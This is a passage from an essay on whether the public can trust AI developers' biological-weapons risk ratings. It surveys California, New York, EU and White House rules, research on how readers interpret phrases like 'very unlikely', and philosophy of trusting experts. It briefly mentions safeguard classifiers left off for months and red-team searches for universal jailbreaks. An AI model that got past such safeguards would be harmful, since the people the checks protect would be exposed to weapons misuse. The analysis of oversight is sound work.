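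The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Anthropic's February 2026 rating shows how hard the ban would be to enforce. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, records that the company repeated its "very low" rating for Claude Mythos Preview. It later withdrew that rating, even for February. Anthropic seems to have acted in good faith, because it didn't know that its contractors' filters were off. It is less clear whether its statement was reasonable, since it had never checked those filters. Anthropic could answer that it regularly tested the classifiers on other platforms and disclosed the gap itself.

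A court would also have to decide whether the difference between "very low" and "low" was material. Anthropic has written that the risk of AI helping people to make such weapons "cannot be quantified" from solid real-world statistics. This may be true, but it is also legally convenient, because a prosecutor could test a claim of "less than one in 10,000 a year" against the company's internal estimates more easily than a claim of "low", which fits a wide range of them.

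SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms. A company could therefore be right that a global disaster is unlikely without telling the public anything about the risk of an attack that kills 60 people.

SB 53 is more effective at making developers disclose information. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Outsiders can then compare the company's promises with its visible conduct. They can't check the evidence behind the risk assessment, because the law doesn't require an independent audit and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Companies must, however, describe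 the kind of information they remove.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But the eleven months without classifiers would probably not have qualified, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the model did not deceive the company. They would not have qualified either under the definition Anthropic proposed for federal law in June 2026, two months after the company had found and closed the gap. A rule requiring developers to report long safeguard failures, harmful or not, would be far more useful for checking misuse claims.

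### New York, Europe and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. That office could eventually give the public more information than company documents do.

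The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act.

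The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office, and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, the fine used in the example of cheap talk. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, and can demand access to a model for testing.

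Developers that follow the Code give the AI Office a detailed report on each model and normally have to involve independent evaluators. The public sees summaries at most. The AI Office could therefore discover that a reassuring statement was wrong, but outsiders have to trust the Office to check and to act on what it finds.

The newest arrangement is the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before they know the standards. OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under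 the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer and largest fine | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | Whether the published documents are complete and consistent with visible conduct |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; $3 million for a repeat violation | Much the same, with annual reports from a state office |
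| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million | Published summaries; the full reports go to the AI Office |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December | Voluntary; no fines | At most, whether a company has hired an auditor |

Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own safety framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The group could make this accusation because OpenAI had to publish its framework, but the framework was vague enough that both sides could cite it. No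 fine is publicly known to have followed, and no developer is known to have been penalized for a false statement about misuse.

These laws do not directly require a published risk rating to give the same impression as the private evidence. Anthropic's June proposal would require developers to publish enough for readers to judge the level of risk much as someone with all the company's information would. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and state publicly whether it agreed, and the government could assign evaluators at random so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. Anthropic's August report might not have met this standard, because its public account of how much AI was speeding up research was more reassuring than the private one.

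## How risk ratings are heard and when distrust is justified

Laws against false statements do little to prevent readers from misunderstanding accurate ones. When a developer rates a risk "very low", the public has to guess what probability the developer means and then decide whether to believe the rating. Psychologists have studied both steps, mostly with climate forecasts and news about nuclear power. Philosophers have asked when a non-expert is right to withhold trust.

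### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability they thought the IPCC meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

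Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the same as "unlikely". The table helped little, since about half of the people who could consult it still gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely above 10%. Putting a range in the sentence brought the median down to 17%, closer to what the IPCC meant but still too high. Readers also differed widely, and a quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%.

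One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may have confused some people and pushed the figure up. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) describes the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Including numbers in the sentence helped.

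Some of the misunderstanding comes from the definitions themselves. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that only about a quarter of British and Australian readers' estimates of what the terms meant fell within the IPCC's ranges. When the researchers redrew the ranges to match how Americans use the words, the share rose to between 40% and 50%. Official definitions also conflict. American intelligence analysts used "very unlikely" for a chance of 5 to 20%, so a 15% chance could be "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

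AI developers' risk ratings come with no table linking words to probabilities. Borrowing the IPCC's would not be enough, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including yearly chances of one in 200 and one in a million. A developer would need a finer scale, with the number printed next to the word every time.

A vague rating can reassure people even when they take it to mean a fairly high probability, so the overestimates of small probabilities in these experiments don't show that such ratings make people worry too much. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) asked 301 British residents about a possible flood. People took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small possibility" about 15%. But when asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 91% of those who read "unlikely"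 chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". "The likelihood is low" had much the same effect as "unlikely", and a developer's "low risk" may too.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, the wording did not affect how concerned people were about global warming.

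### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer might avoid numbers for fear that a wide range would make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best test of this fear, a set of five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

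The table gives the pooled effects from the four online experiments, relative to stating no uncertainty. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Numerical range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

So a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague verbal caveat reduced it a little and reduced trust in the number considerably more. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding a range did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. A contested topic did not change the result either. People who disliked immigration trusted migration statistics less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty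 in the same way as everyone else.

When Anthropic described a risk in February as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", it used the kind of wording that did worst in these experiments. The comparison is loose, because van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, mostly official statistics, rather than a company's forecast about its own product. Their ranges were also narrower. The widest, 17,000 to 215,000, spans a factor of about 13, whereas Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons spans a factor of 400. Readers might correctly conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows the answer.

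### How people lose trust, and regain it

The best-known account of why trust is fragile is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which argued that conflicts over risk come from a political and social system that destroys trust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. Slovic and his colleagues showed people 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers and found that bad items lowered trust by an average of 4.7 points and good ones raised it by 3.1, on a scale from −7 to +7.

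Later researchers found that much of this asymmetry depends on what people already think. When Eiser and Mathew White tested the same kind of news about the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed more favourably than nuclear power, good news had the larger effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm opinions interpreted events to fit those opinions. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still counted for more, as Slovic had found.

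Real disasters may also change opinion less than the experiments suggest. Eiser had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. When he contacted them again afterward, opposition had grown only modestly, and their earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their new ones.

In another experiment, Eiser and White varied whether a plant's managers had raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, and whether they had been open about it. Trust rose when managers openly admitted a false alarm. It fell by far the most when they missed a danger and concealed the mistake, and much less when they missed one but admitted it. The researchers call these results preliminary and expect that repeated false alarms would eventually reduce trust.

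Anthropic went eleven months without classifiers for its contractors. This most resembles a missed danger that the company admitted, though Anthropic took four months to admit it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as dangerous without definitive evidence, which may turn out to have been a false alarm that the company was open about. If people react to AI companies as they did to the imaginary plant, over-caution will reduce trust in developers less than the developers fear.

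### What surveys of trust in AI companies can show

Most Americans already doubt that companies will use AI responsibly. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of the 5,410 American adults it surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the roughly 1,000 AI experts it surveyed. In a May 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, about 31% of Americans said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier.

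Neither question mentioned biological weapons or a developer's risk rating. Someone worried about jobs or biased hiring software could give the same answer as someone worried about a pandemic, and "businesses" includes any shop that uses a chatbot. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

Even a perfect survey of trust would say little about whether a particular claim is false, because the public can't see whether a company's classifiers work. Suppose 65% of people would distrust a developer whose safeguards were bad and 60% would distrust one whose safeguards were good. If one developer in five has bad safeguards, learning that a randomly chosen person distrusts a developer raises the chance that its safeguards are bad only from 20% to 21%:

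(0.2 × 0.65) ÷ (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.60) ≈ 0.21

Distrust from someone who has read the company's logs would be much stronger evidence, because that person's opinion probably depends on what the logs contain.

The public also distrusted business long before AI. In the British surveys that Eiser and White describe, businesses and government were among the least trusted sources on mobile phones and polluted land, while scientists and doctors were trusted more. People tend to trust sources that seem knowledgeable, concerned about the public and open. These are sensible criteria, but a company that shows no concern for the public can still have its numbers right.

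### Judging an expert without being one

Whether an assurance deserves belief depends on its evidence and on who vouches for it. An invented developer, Larkfield, says the risk that its new model will contribute to a biological catastrophe is "very low", meaning less than one in a million a year. Larkfield's own safety team made the assessment, citing a trial in which two of 20 novices completed a laboratory task with the model and two of 20 did so without it. Hired hackers also spent 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. A consultancy that Larkfield paid has read the report and agrees, and three rival developers give their own models the same rating.

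The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. The novice usually can't check the science, but can look at how well each expert answers objections, who else agrees, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them and how often they have been right.

Larkfield's team may have excellent qualifications, but the agreement of others is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman pointed out that more experts strengthen a claim only if they reached their views at least partly independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says support his claim no more than one would. The consultancy saw only what Larkfield chose to write, and the three rivals may all be relying on the same belief that novices lack tacit knowledge.

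A track record is more useful. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when astronomers said it would. Larkfield could predict how often public jailbreaks of its model will appear and let everyone check. Accurate predictions would show that Larkfield understands its safeguards, but not that it can estimate a one-in-a-million risk.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argued in 2011 that ordinary people with internet access can also judge whether experts are honest and responsible. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, earlier misleading statements, avoiding review by other experts, and repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it. Suppose a statistician objects that Larkfield's trial was too small because its results are compatible with anything from an 84% fall in the success rate to a sixfold rise. If Larkfield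 replies only that the trial found no effect, a reader who knows no virology can see that Larkfield has not answered the objection.

None of these signs is decisive alone. Almost everyone who understands a new technology has a stake in it, including many critics. Most of the physicists who correctly judged the Large Hadron Collider safe worked for the laboratory that built it. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't justify believing the opposite of what the company claims.

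Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust. A person or company making a claim is trustworthy if they are honest, competent and reliable, but other people can trust those who aren't or distrust those who are. To avoid both mistakes, people need evidence they can assess. More disclosure doesn't always provide this, since Larkfield could publish 300 pages and leave most readers no better able to judge whether it is trustworthy.

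O'Neill suggests that people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable, as a clothes shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't want. Larkfield could promise to withdraw its model if an outside team broke the safeguards within a stated number of hours, and to let the team publish the result either way. A careless developer that made this promise would be likely to have to withdraw its model and lose the revenue from it.

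### How much evidence is enough

Larkfield might pass most of these tests and still not have given the public enough to rely on. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

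Suppose a government can accept Larkfield's assurance or insist on four more months of tests. The delay would cost $500 million, and the tests would find any serious flaw in time for Larkfield to fix it. If the assurance is sound, the expected loss from a catastrophe is at most $10 million a year, small enough to ignore here. If it is unsound, suppose the risk is one in 1,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $10 billion. Over the model's first year, accepting the assurance is the cheaper choice only if:

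chance that the assurance is unsound × $10 billion < $500 million

The government therefore needs to be more than 95% confident in Larkfield's reasoning. If the danger were bad tax advice with an expected cost of $1 billion, confidence above 50% would be enough.

If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the assurance is unsound, it should insist on the tests, even though it believes Larkfield is probably right. Distrust in this sense means not yet relying on a claim, and it can be justified even when the claim is true.

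Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This is a good reason for developers to publish numbers, because a verbal rating such as "very low" doesn't give the probability but implies that it is acceptable. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

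Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, showed that such decisions occur throughout a study. For example, toxicologists have to decide whether an ambiguous slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. Gupta and colleagues made a similar choice in their planning trial when they relied on the scientific experts' estimate rather than the much higher one from experts in terrorist operations. An outsider who sees only the final verdict can't tell how much it depends on that choice.

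Douglas also argues that values can help decide how much evidence to demand but can't replace evidence, a limit that applies to critics. The horror of a pandemic is a good reason to test Larkfield's classifiers harder, but it doesn't make them more likely to fail.

### The costs of distrust

People who distrust every assurance will reject the sound ones too. In February 1998 a paper in *The Lancet* suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. British health officials correctly said the vaccine was safe. But the government had admitted less than two years earlier that beef had probably infected people, and many parents did not believe the new assurance. Vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and measles returned.

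Too much distrust of AI developers could also do harm, for instance by keeping capable models from scientists who work on vaccines. Experts who hedge everything can lose the public's attention. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that knowledge can have negative value if the people who hold it present it so hesitantly that "other, overstated claims push it aside".

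Distrust can also punish the wrong companies. Suppose a developer that admits a fault loses two points of public trust, while one that hides a fault loses six if somebody exposes it. A company that cares only about its reputation will admit the fault if:

2 < chance of exposure × 6

If a company is penalised three times as heavily for a fault that others expose as for one it admits, and it considers only those penalties, it will admit a fault only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the public halves the penalty for admitting a fault, that threshold falls to one in six. If people distrust all developers equally whatever they do, a company gains nothing by admitting faults. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors rightly lowered confidence in its ratings, but treating a silent competitor as safer because of it would teach every company to keep quiet.

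These arguments are strong against blanket distrust but weaker against doubting a particular figure. Parents who doubted the MMR vaccine could have checked large studies from several countries by researchers independent of the British government. For most misuse ratings, the public has only the developer's assessment and partial outside tests. The harm doubt does also depends on how people act on it. Asking Larkfield for a larger trial would do far less harm than banning its model, and if the company is right, the trial will help show it.
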